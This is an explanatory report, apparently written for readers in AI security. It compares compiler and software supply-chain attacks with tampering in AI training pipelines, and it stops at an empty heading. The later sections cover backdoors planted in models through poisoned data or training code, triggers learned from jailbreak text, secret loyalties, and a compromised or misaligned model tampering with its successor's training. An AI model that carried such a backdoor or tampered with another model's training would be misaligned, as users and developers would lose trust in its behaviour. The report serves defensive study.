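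Wheeler supports the method with a formal proof and tests on four compilers. Two were small compilers for the language Lisp, a correct version and a deliberately tampered one, both written by Wolfgang Goerigk. Each could reproduce itself from the clean source. Diverse double-compiling gave an exact match for the correct version and a mismatch for the tampered one, and the differing parts included code that looked for a login program. Wheeler also used Intel's C compiler to check a version of GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, and eventually got an exact match. The Lisp test shows that the method can detect Thompson's attack, and the GCC test shows that it works on a large, widely used compiler. Wheeler did not test it on a large compiler with a backdoor, but the argument for the method does not depend on the compiler's size.

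### The assumptions behind the comparison

The method needs deterministic compilation, meaning a compiler built from S must always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler's fourth test, on a small C compiler called tcc, failed at first partly because tcc wrote out two bytes it had never initialized. Ordinary programs ignored those bytes, so nobody had needed to fix them. Timestamps in the output can also make it differ between runs. Checking a training run by repeating it requires the same determinism.

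The tester also needs the exact source code and build settings that produced the suspect compiler. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough information to recreate it. Wheeler then built his own copy, but it did not match. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process reused one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to its documentation, so the executable contained output from two compilers. The executable matched after he corrected the process.

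A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, though the cause may be an innocent bug. Investigating can take a lot of work, but the tester can start by looking at where the two files, which should be identical, differ.

The test still assumes that the independent compiler, T, does not share the tampering in the suspect compiler, A. If T contained the same alterations as A, then X and Y would contain them too, and the tampered compiler would pass. T can have bugs and even malicious code, as long as neither affects these two compilations. It can also be slow and lack most of the features programmers want, because it has to compile only one program.

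The defender can choose T long after the attack, or write a new compiler and keep it secret. To be sure of avoiding detection, an attacker would have to put matching alterations into every compiler the defender might choose. Wheeler suggests repeating the test with several compilers, and recommends ones that share no code or ancestry with the suspect. An old compiler kept on protected media is also a good choice, since its makers could hardly have prepared it to attack a program that did not yet exist.

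A successful diverse double-compiling test shows that a compiler's executable matches its source, but not that the source is safe. Wheeler cites a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly added usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. The test would not normally catch behaviour that the compiler's own developers had put there. Reviewers still have to read the source, and reading only the latest version may not be enough. An attacker could add self-reproducing code to one release and remove it from the source of the next, leaving a tampered executable behind. Wheeler advises running the test on every release before using it to compile the next one.

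### Building up from a small program

Diverse double-compiling requires the defender to trust that two compilers are independent. Bootstrapping from a small program relies on inspection instead. It starts with a seed, an executable small enough for a person to check instruction by instruction. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool from readable source code, and each tool builds the next in the same way until the chain reaches a full compiler. A backdoor in the final compiler would have to come from the seed, the readable source code, or the machine and operating system that run the chain.

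Go uses a partial version of this idea. Cox explains that each release of its compiler can be built with an earlier one, starting from version 1.4, which is written in C. No Go compiler has to compile itself, so there is no loop in which a backdoor could survive without appearing in the source. But the chain is only as trustworthy as the C compiler used to build version 1.4.

The GNU Mes project goes further back, providing a small C compiler and an interpreter for the language Scheme from which developers can build a whole operating system, GNU Guix. Guix still needed some ready-made executables to start from, and Wheeler reports that Mes has helped to halve their size more than once. The project eventually aims to build everything from source. Shrinking these executables matters because a single altered one can corrupt everything built from it, as the trusting-trust experiment described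 earlier showed on a Linux distribution.

The two methods can also be combined. Developers applied diverse double-compiling to the Mes compiler on three Linux-based systems, each with a different major version of GCC, and got identical files. Wheeler welcomes this as the first publicly acknowledged use of diverse double-compiling outside his own work, but he considers the evidence limited because the compilers were all versions of GCC and the systems shared many components, including the Linux kernel. Tampering old enough to be present in all three versions could have gone unnoticed. The developers later repeated the test with tcc, a separate compiler, and again got the same file.

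Neither method removes the need to trust the hardware. Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could in principle be extended to chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Chips have small manufacturing defects that would show up as differences, and contracts often forbid even a chip's designers from seeing exactly what the factory puts on it.

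## How are release pipelines attacked now, and which checks expose the tampering?

Between 2024 and 2026, attackers put malicious code into official releases of two widely used open-source programs, XZ Utils and LiteLLM, without tampering with a compiler. They did this once by becoming a trusted maintainer, once by stealing a publishing credential and once by pointing a release pipeline at the wrong source code. Each time, the released files differed from what the project's public repository would have produced. Users could in principle have found the tampering by comparing the two, but few people do, and the comparison is difficult for some software. Reproducible builds, provenance and signed attestations are meant to make the comparison easier or replace parts of it.

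### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include its library, liblzma. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the project largely alone for years when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes in 2021. In 2022 other accounts complained that Collin worked too slowly and urged him to share the job. Many observers now think these accounts belonged to the same operation. By 2023 the attacker was publishing releases as Jia Tan, without having needed to break into anything. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

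Like many older projects, XZ Utils published each release as a compressed archive of source code and ready-made build scripts. Linux distributions usually built their packages from this archive instead of the repository. The archives for versions 5.6.0 (24 February 2024) and 5.6.1 (9 March 2024) contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. The malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. These files looked normal because a compression project needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and they did nothing by themselves.

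When a distribution built its package from the archive, the altered script extracted the hidden code and linked it into liblzma. Building directly from the repository produced a library without the hidden code. On several distributions, the SSH server, which lets administrators log in remotely, loads liblzma indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands without logging in.

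Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident. While measuring performance on a Debian test system, he noticed that SSH logins used too much processor time and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. If the backdoor had been more efficient, he might have had no reason to investigate. He traced the delay to liblzma and then to the release archive, and disclosed the backdoor on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. By then it had reached testing and development versions of Debian, Fedora and openSUSE, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

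Collin confirmed on the project's website that Jia Tan had created and signed both archives. The signatures were valid and came from someone the project had authorised to make them. Comparing an archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but also harmless differences, because these archives normally include generated files that developers don't keep in the repository. Anyone checking would have had to regenerate those files and explain any remaining differences.

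### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets developers send requests to many companies' language models through a single interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. Attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities.

According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group TeamPCP misused one of Trivy's service accounts on 19 March to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. A tag is a label that a project can move from one version of its code to another, so users who asked for an older version by its tag could receive the malicious code. Asking for a version by its hash avoids this.

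JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest available version of Trivy on every run, without fixing a version or checking a hash. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing to the Python Package Index (PyPI) and to container image registries. The malicious scanner could therefore read all of these credentials, although a vulnerability scanner doesn't need them.

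LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports initial evidence that the attackers bypassed the release pipeline and uploaded two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. An advisory on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) attributes the uploads to a credential exposed through Trivy. On this evidence, the attackers tampered with the publication step, which they reached through a build tool. Researchers at Endor Labs told ITPro that the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. The code stole passwords, keys and other credentials from the computers where it ran, and in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

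The first of the two versions appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, whereas Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. LiteLLM's advice to users covers installations up to 16:00 UTC, the safer cutoff for anyone searching old logs. Snyk reports 3.4 million downloads a day, which would be about 94,000 in 40 minutes, although many would have been for older versions.

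People outside the project reported the compromise. *liteLLM compromised?*, a discussion on the Python community's forum, quotes a warning from someone who had found a credential-stealing file in version 1.82.8. According to BoostSecurity, the security researcher Rami McCarthy published a detailed analysis within hours and connected the attack to Trivy.

LiteLLM then checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. Its staff computed each file's hash, searched for known signs of the malware and compared the contents with the matching version in the repository. Every release matched. The same comparison would have exposed 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 immediately. It is much easier for Python packages than it would have been for SolarWinds' Orion, because a Python package is mostly readable source code.

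The March attack on LiteLLM did a lot of damage despite the brief exposure. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including Samsung's and Cisco's. A link to a domain does not prove that the attackers got into the company's systems. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its build specified exact versions of its dependencies and so never fetched the malicious ones.

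### LiteLLM, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a new pipeline. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes a private release repository, signed container images and a sole publishing account tied to one office laptop. LiteLLM also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI gives a named workflow a short-lived credential for uploads, so there is no long-lived password to steal. Seven months later, the new pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

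The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's final account. On 27 May, somebody at the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal service that runs AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the service, which held a GitHub access token (a string used in place of a password) so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that person's permissions. The same evening, the attacker used it to obtain the tokens of two engineers who could manage releases.

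Early reports gave a different explanation. Help Net Security wrote that the tokens had come from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server, based on what LiteLLM believed on 21 October. LiteLLM has since said that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete, and it treats its 23 October analysis as authoritative.

On the morning of 21 October, the attacker overrode the protections on the release code and switched the pipeline's source from the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, to Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike that the attacker controlled. The pipeline fetched that code, built it, signed the container images and published everything under LiteLLM's name. IT-Administrator reports that the official source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub never contained the malware.

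LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start a release and the account on the office laptop to approve it. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule to ship bug fixes more often, so any engineer could now approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's. The old rule would probably have stopped the release, because an approval that depends on a physical device is much harder to steal this way. Nobody has said whether the attacker, who had held the tokens for eleven days, was waiting for the change or got lucky.

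The Python package appeared at 11:39 UTC and stayed available for 104 minutes, until 13:23. The container images went out at 11:46, and by 14:20 all the affected labels on Docker Hub had been removed or pointed to clean images again. Security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). In The Hacker News' timeline, Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06. The rest of the delay was the time it took to get the files withdrawn.

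Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company Socket found that the container image's build records named the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. The attacker had deleted the logs of the release runs, but these records still showed the mismatch. A person reading quickly could easily miss the extra hyphen, while a program that compares the names exactly would catch it. The check helps only before installation, because the malware ran the next time Python started. About four and a half hours after collecting the first credentials, the attacker was already testing some of them on Amazon's cloud service.

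### AI developers' tools as targets

LiteLLM is an attractive target because the computers that run it often hold access keys for several AI companies and cloud services. Less than a month after the October attack, somebody published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) credits the discovery to the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket. The malware looked for credentials from cloud services and Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, among others. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes. The second appeared two minutes later, and PyPI quarantined it after about eight minutes.

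How the attacker got in is not publicly known. They could still publish after PyPI removed the first version, so the removal had not cut off their access. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted on 22 November that Microsoft had not explained what happened. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, a Bulgarian news report, cites The Register as reporting unauthorised access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Microsoft has not confirmed this, and even if true, it would not explain how the attacker got into the account.

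Outsiders caught all of these PyPI releases within hours, which suggests that waiting before adopting new versions is a simple defence. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a waiting period for every package in their pipeline. A one-week wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks and the agent-framework attack. It would not have helped against XZ Utils, which went unnoticed for 34 days, or SolarWinds, which went unnoticed for most of a year. The PyPI malware immediately began stealing credentials and sending them over the network, which researchers could notice. A backdoor that stays inactive until triggered gives them much less to notice. Waiting also works only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime.

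### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source in the same specified environment gets exactly the same artifact. An independent party, often called a rebuilder, fetches the declared source, recreates the environment, runs the build and compares the result's hash with that of the published file. If the hashes match, the published file is what that source and those tools produce. If they don't, either somebody tampered with one of the builds or the two environments differed in a way that affected the output.

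Most builds aren't reproducible by default. A compiler may write the current time or the name of the build folder into a file. A packaging tool may store files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers fix these problems one at a time, for example by replacing the current time with the date of the last change to the source. The project also has to publish a record of the build environment, including the exact version of every tool. Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, keeps such a record for each package it builds.

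Anyone can do the verification, and volunteers and distributions run rebuilders for large collections of packages. A user who doesn't want to build anything can choose to install a package only if several rebuilders report the same hash. An attacker would then have to compromise the official build server and those rebuilders in the same way.

Rebuilding is a reliable check only if the rebuilder starts from the right source. For XZ Utils, two honest rebuilders working from the release archive would have run the same altered script and produced the same backdoored library, so their agreement would have been misleading. A rebuild from the repository would have produced a different library. For LiteLLM's October release, a rebuilder that took the source location from the build records would have fetched the lookalike code and might well have got a match.

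The rebuild check also assumes that the rebuilders aren't all using the same tampered compiler, which Wheeler's diverse double-compiling addresses separately. For a closed-source program such as Orion, only the supplier and anyone it gives the source to can do the rebuild.

### SLSA build levels

Many projects can't reproduce their builds, and few users have time to try. Provenance takes less work, because the user reads a record of the build instead of repeating it. The SLSA specification defines what this record should contain and how far users can rely on it. The record gives the hash of the artifact, the platform that built it, the type of build, the settings the requester chose and, where the platform can list them, the dependencies it fetched. The settings normally include the source repository.

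| Build level | What SLSA requires | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Changing the artifact or its provenance after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | One build corrupting another, or a build forging its own provenance |

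A level describes how hard it would be to falsify the provenance record, not whether the software is safe. If the source code is malicious, a level 3 platform will still build it and produce accurate, properly signed provenance for it.

Whoever receives the artifact is responsible for verifying it, whether that is a package registry, a company's deployment system or a single user. The verifier first checks the signature and that the hash matches the file, then checks that the build platform is one they trust for this package. Finally, they compare the source repository and other settings with the values they expect. If they skip this comparison, they know that a trusted platform built the file but don't know whether it used the expected source and settings.

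If LiteLLM's pipeline had met level 3, the October attack would have passed every check except the last comparison. The release's provenance would have had a valid signature, listed the usual build platform, and correctly listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm. A user who only required level 3 provenance would have installed the release, but a rule that LiteLLM must come from BerriAI/litellm would have blocked it.

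The expected value also has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. The attacker in October had owner access to all of LiteLLM's repositories, so an expected value stored in one of them would have offered little protection. Users can instead keep their own copy, taken from earlier releases, and treat any change as a reason to stop and ask. This causes some false alarms, because projects occasionally move or rename their repositories.

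Provenance would have been less useful against the SolarWinds attack. The build server fetched source code from the correct repository, so an accurate record of the source would have shown nothing wrong. The isolation required at SLSA Level 3 would have helped, because a clean environment for every build would not have contained the SUNSPOT malware. But isolation does not remove malware from the build platform itself, and SLSA's guarantees depend on that platform being uncompromised.

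### In-toto and Sigstore attestations

SLSA provenance describes a build as a whole. Researchers at New York University led the development of in-toto, a system that can cover every step of a release and who was allowed to carry it out. The project's owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the expected steps, such as fetching the source, compiling it and packaging the result. The layout also names the keys that may sign for each step and sets rules for its input and output files.

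Whoever carries out a step then signs a record containing the hashes of the step's input and output files. A verifier checks each record against the layout and confirms that the files leaving one step are the same as those entering the next. If someone swaps a file between fetching and compiling, the hashes no longer match. In-toto also defines the general attestation format that SLSA provenance uses, which ties a signed statement to the hash of an artifact.

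For XZ Utils, a layout could have required every file in the release archive to come from the repository or from an approved tool that generates build scripts. The altered script would have broken that rule. But Jia Tan was a maintainer and might have helped write the layout, so the check would have worked only if Collin or the distributions had controlled the layout.

In-toto would probably have missed SUNSPOT. The standard in-toto tool hashes the input files before a step begins and the output files after it ends, and SUNSPOT swapped the source file in between. In-toto would have recorded the backdoored component as the step's normal output. Splitting the work into smaller steps would not have helped much, because SUNSPOT swapped the file while a single tool was running.

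Sigstore is a set of free services that makes signing easier because signers don't have to keep a private key for years. This seems to matter because Schorlemmer and colleagues found that few artifacts carry signatures. For each signature, the signer creates a new pair of keys and proves its identity through an existing account. In an automated pipeline, this is usually the workflow's identity. A certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that connects the new key to this identity. The signer signs the artifact, Sigstore records the event in a searchable public log, and the signer discards the private key.

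The verifier checks that the certificate names the expected identity and that the signature is in the log. A project can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. These safeguards work only if the account provider and the certificate authority confirm identities correctly, and only authorized people control the account or workflow with the expected identity.

In March the attackers used a stolen credential to upload two versions of LiteLLM from outside the pipeline. Users would have rejected both if LiteLLM had already been signing its packages through Sigstore with the pipeline's identity, and if they had required that signature. LiteLLM began signing its container images soon afterwards with cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, though it used a stored key. In October the pipeline itself did the signing, so the signatures didn't protect people who relied on them.

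LiteLLM replaced the key on 23 October and by 15 November had switched to signing without a stored key, which leaves one less secret to steal. But the new method probably would not have stopped the October release either, because the workflow that ran was LiteLLM's own and Sigstore would have confirmed that. Users would still have had to check where the source came from.

### Software bills of materials

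A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. It typically gives each component's supplier, name, version and position in the dependency tree, often with a hash. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The US government began asking its suppliers for these lists under an executive order of May 2021, a few months after the SolarWinds attack became public.

Suppliers usually generate the list during or after the build, and customers compare it with published lists of vulnerable or malicious versions. This comparison is mainly useful after someone has discovered an attack. On 24 March, a company with up-to-date lists for all its software could have searched them for litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Without those lists, its staff would have had to inspect each system, and some would not have known that they used LiteLLM because another package had installed it.

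The list gives each component's name and version but doesn't show whether the component has been tampered with. An accurate list for a system with the XZ backdoor would have shown liblzma 5.6.1, which until 29 March 2024 looked like any other recent version. Most lists also leave out the tools used to build the program. LiteLLM's list would not have included the Trivy scanner, which ran in the pipeline but was never part of the package. A list of build tools and their versions would have helped LiteLLM notice, between 19 and 24 March, that it had been running a malicious scanner.

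### The checks applied to the four attacks

The table shows whether each of these checks would expose each of the four attacks, assuming the project had set up the check properly and somebody ran it before installing the release. The independent rebuild starts from the project's own repository, and the Sigstore check verifies only who signed the release.

| Attack | Independent rebuild | SLSA provenance compared with the expected source | In-toto records of each step | Sigstore signature from the expected identity | Software bill of materials |
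|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Exposes it, but only SolarWinds had the source | Misses it, because the repository was correct | Probably misses it, because the swap took place within one step | Misses it, because SolarWinds' own process signed | Finds affected copies after disclosure |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Exposes it | Exposes it only if the verifier expects the repository and not the archive | Exposes it if the rules cover every file in the archive | Misses it, because an authorised maintainer signed | Finds affected copies after disclosure |
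| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Exposes it | Exposes it, because the pipeline had produced no provenance for these files | Exposes it, because the build records would be missing | Exposes it, because the attackers uploaded from outside the pipeline | Finds affected copies after disclosure, but omits Trivy |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Exposes it | Exposes it, because the source was Berri-AI/litellm | Exposes it if the source needs a signature from a key the attacker lacks | Probably misses it, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed | Finds affected copies after disclosure |

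## Which parts of a training pipeline play the compiler's role, and have any been attacked?

The closest equivalent of a compiler is the training code together with its runtime, the software that carries out its calculations. Together they turn a dataset into a model, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. An intern interfered with training at ByteDance, someone got a malicious package onto computers running PyTorch, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face through its dataset-processing software. But there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using training infrastructure to plant a backdoor in a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

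### The two pipelines side by side

| Build pipeline | Training pipeline | What tampering there could change |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data | The examples the model learns from, and so its behaviour |
| Dependencies | Software libraries | Any calculation that uses the library, and any file or key the library's code can reach |
| Compiler | Training code and runtime | The examples actually used, the loss, the gradients or the new weights, while the stored dataset stays clean |
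| Build server | Training cluster (the machines that run the training) | Any of the above, plus saved checkpoints and logs |
| Binary (the compiled program) | Weights | The model's behaviour directly, or the whole model if the attacker substitutes another |
| Signature | Model signature | Whether users can detect a swapped file |

Training code counts as source under SLSA's definition because developers write and review it, but it also does the compiler's job. Reviewers have a chance to catch a malicious edit to its repository. But if an attacker changes only the copy on the cluster, or a library the code calls, the repository stays clean, as SolarWinds' did.

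The invoice company could therefore check every scan in its dataset, read all its training code, and still get a model that misreads one supplier's totals. Researchers have built such attacks in experiments.

### Where the comparison holds

Software builds and model training both depend on a step that people trust but rarely check. Signing a model helps against what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained separately. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their provenance at each stage. In an undated blog post written alone, Banerjee adds that operators should keep checking a deployed model against a reference hash. But all of these checks would pass if the tampering happened before signing, as it did with SolarWinds' releases.

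As with a compromised compiler, one attack on a training pipeline can reach many products. AI developers rely heavily on public datasets and pretrained models, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. No single organisation can fully vet all of this material. If 200 companies fine-tune the same base model, an attacker who plants a backdoor during its training could affect all 200 products without breaking into any of those companies. Fine-tuning might weaken or remove the backdoor, though, whereas a program that includes a compromised library normally gets the malicious code unchanged.

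Banerjee also suggests that if many AI agents share one backdoored base model, an agent that encounters the trigger could repeat it in messages to other agents and activate the backdoor in them. He describes this as a quick idea that he hasn't fully tested.

Thompson's self-reproducing compiler has a less exact counterpart in machine learning. Compiler developers routinely use one version to build the next. A model doesn't normally run its successor's training, but it may write some of the code or generate some of the data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that AI companies already use their models for coding and want to automate more of their research, which would give a compromised or misaligned model opportunities to tamper with its successor.

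### Where the comparison weakens

A compiler applies fixed rules to source code, so an attacker who adds an instruction can predict fairly well what the program will do. Training is statistical, and a model's behaviour depends on all the examples together. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of public training data a "spray and pray" operation, because outsiders can't tell whether their text will survive filtering, enter the dataset or have the intended effect. Later training may also remove what the model learned from the poisoned text. An attacker who controls the training code can avoid the filters, but the model still has to learn the backdoor without getting noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

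Repeating the work is also a weaker check on training, because a mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering than it would be for a reproducible build. Even without tampering, two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights unless the developers have taken special care. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the numbers can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A cluster that divides its sums among many processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and small differences can grow over thousands of updates.

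Nobody can read the weights as code either. Analysts could decompile the SolarWinds component, but no comparable tool turns weights back into the examples and calculations that produced them. The IARPA programme tested methods for finding statistical oddities in the weights. These methods worked best on small models when other models were available for comparison, and much less well on large models. Reese and colleagues report more success with trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that activates the backdoor, but this takes a lot of computing. They consider the traditional methods unworkable for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

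Even finding a trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it. The programme found that models develop similar weaknesses by themselves when they learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Investigators can ask who wrote a block of code in a suspicious program, but a model may respond oddly to one kind of picture without anyone having intended it.

The payload can also sit openly in the training data. Poisoned text is part of the declared input, so it resembles a malicious change to a source repository more than Thompson's attack, in which the source was clean. The poisoned text is hard to find among billions of words. Banerjee suggests running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This requires a lot of computing and a reliable record of the training data. The method would probably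 miss a backdoor whose trigger came from tampered training code, because that trigger need not appear in the dataset.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on models into sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less intelligent or more expensive to run), and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A saboteur might make the invoice model misread one total in ten, while someone subverting it might make it accept inflated invoices from one supplier.

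Sabotage is generally easier to notice, because a weaker model tends to do worse on tests. Adding random noise to the weights, for instance, sharply raises the loss, which developers can see by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints. Banerjee warns that developers in a hurry may skip such comparisons. He also notes that an attack could harm a model's practical work without lowering its test scores, and that even a visible decline might be hard to trace. The Stuxnet malware showed operators normal readings while it damaged Iranian centrifuges.

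Subversion includes a consistent political bias, a backdoor with a trigger, and what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker in many situations without a trigger. Evaluators can detect a broad bias by asking many political questions, but a backdoor that responds to one obscure phrase is much harder to find. Such a backdoor also affects fewer users, unless the attacker can place the phrase where it will do the most damage. Banerjee doubts his and Aarne's scenario of a coding model that inserts bugs into American software, because he thinks testing before release would quite plausibly expose a trigger that common.

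Banerjee and Aarne's report does not cover sabotage that introduces bugs into training infrastructure to slow down AI development, though they consider it "quite plausible". The best-known case of interference with training is similar.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, fired an intern in August 2024 and publicly confirmed this on 19 October. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. According to the South China Morning Post, the intern worked on an advertising technology team, and ByteDance reported the misconduct to the intern's university and to industry associations.

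The scale of the damage is disputed. Rogelberg's (2024) headline for *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* put it at $10 million. International Business Times' *TikTok Owner Fires Intern For Sabotaging AI Research, Downplays Damage* reports that ByteDance called claims of losses in the millions "grossly exaggerated" and denied that the intern had disrupted a system with more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance also said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the incident, but the larger figures came from online rumours.

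Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, reports that the intern used malicious code. The quoted part of ByteDance's statement doesn't explain the method, so it is unclear whether the code changed the training calculations, damaged files or stopped jobs from running. The evidence that somebody interfered with training is good, because the company admitted it. That evidence points to sabotage, and nothing in these reports suggests the intern tried to plant a backdoor.

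The case also fits Banerjee and Aarne's concern about junior staff. Researchers and engineers who train models can directly access the code, data and weights, and their work attracts less attention than an unusual request from an executive would. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack as moderately likely, but less likely than an attack by a government.

### The malicious PyTorch dependency

PyTorch is a library for building and training models, and its nightly version is a test release updated daily. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip, Python's standard installer, also received a malicious package called torchtriton.

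PyTorch kept its torchtriton package in its own package index, but pip gave precedence to any package of the same name on PyPI, the public index. An attacker registered the name there and uploaded a malicious copy, which pip installed instead of the real package. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company's record of the incident, classifies this as dependency confusion. The attacker didn't need to break into PyTorch or alter its repository.

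According to PyTorch's account, published on 31 December, the package collected the computer's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. It also read SSH keys, used to log in to other machines, and up to the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, skipping files of about 100 kilobytes or more. It sent this data out disguised as requests to look up internet addresses. The malicious program ran only when somebody's code loaded the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so some people who installed it probably had no data stolen. Users of PyTorch's stable version were unaffected.

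The evidence for this attack is strong, because PyTorch identified the malicious file and published its hash. The package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz, but outsiders can't easily check either claim.

Triton is a compiler that translates code for graphics processors. An attacker who replaced it could in principle have altered the calculations used in training. The malicious code reached a sensitive part of the training software, but PyTorch reports only the theft of data, so the case doesn't show that any model was changed. The stolen keys could still have helped with a second attack, as the credentials stolen from LiteLLM's pipeline did in March 2026. PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

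### Public text and DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. They cite *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), which concerns a public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules) for more than 25 models.

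Figueroa and Pliny report that, even without a live internet connection, R1 could be made to drop its restrictions by a prompt mentioning Pliny's work. They concluded that R1 must have learned the technique from the repository during training. They also cite a July 2024 prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, that poisoned data would take about six months to affect new models. R1 began responding to the prompt about six months later.

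This evidence is indirect, because Figueroa and Pliny show none of DeepSeek's training data, and R1 could have learned about Pliny from news articles or social media posts. The prompt also asked openly for unrestricted behaviour, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. They could have tested this by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one and checking whether the prompt still worked. The six-month delay fits their explanation, but it would fit equally well if R1 had learned from other public writing about jailbreaks.

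Banerjee's blog post gives a different example, saying that xAI's Grok 4 would drop its safety restrictions in response to a short tag containing Pliny's name because its training data included so many of Pliny's posts on X. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. If this explanation is right, a model can learn a working trigger from public text even when nobody meant to plant one.

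Deliberate attempts to influence models through public text have had less visible effect. Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites, has published millions of articles aimed at the programs that collect text for AI companies. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had changed a model through training. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. Chatbots referred to Pravda sites mostly in answers on narrow topics with little reliable coverage, where a web search may find nothing better.

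All of these cases concern data. Even if Figueroa and Pliny are right about R1, the text was public on GitHub, and DeepSeek's training code could have worked as intended.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

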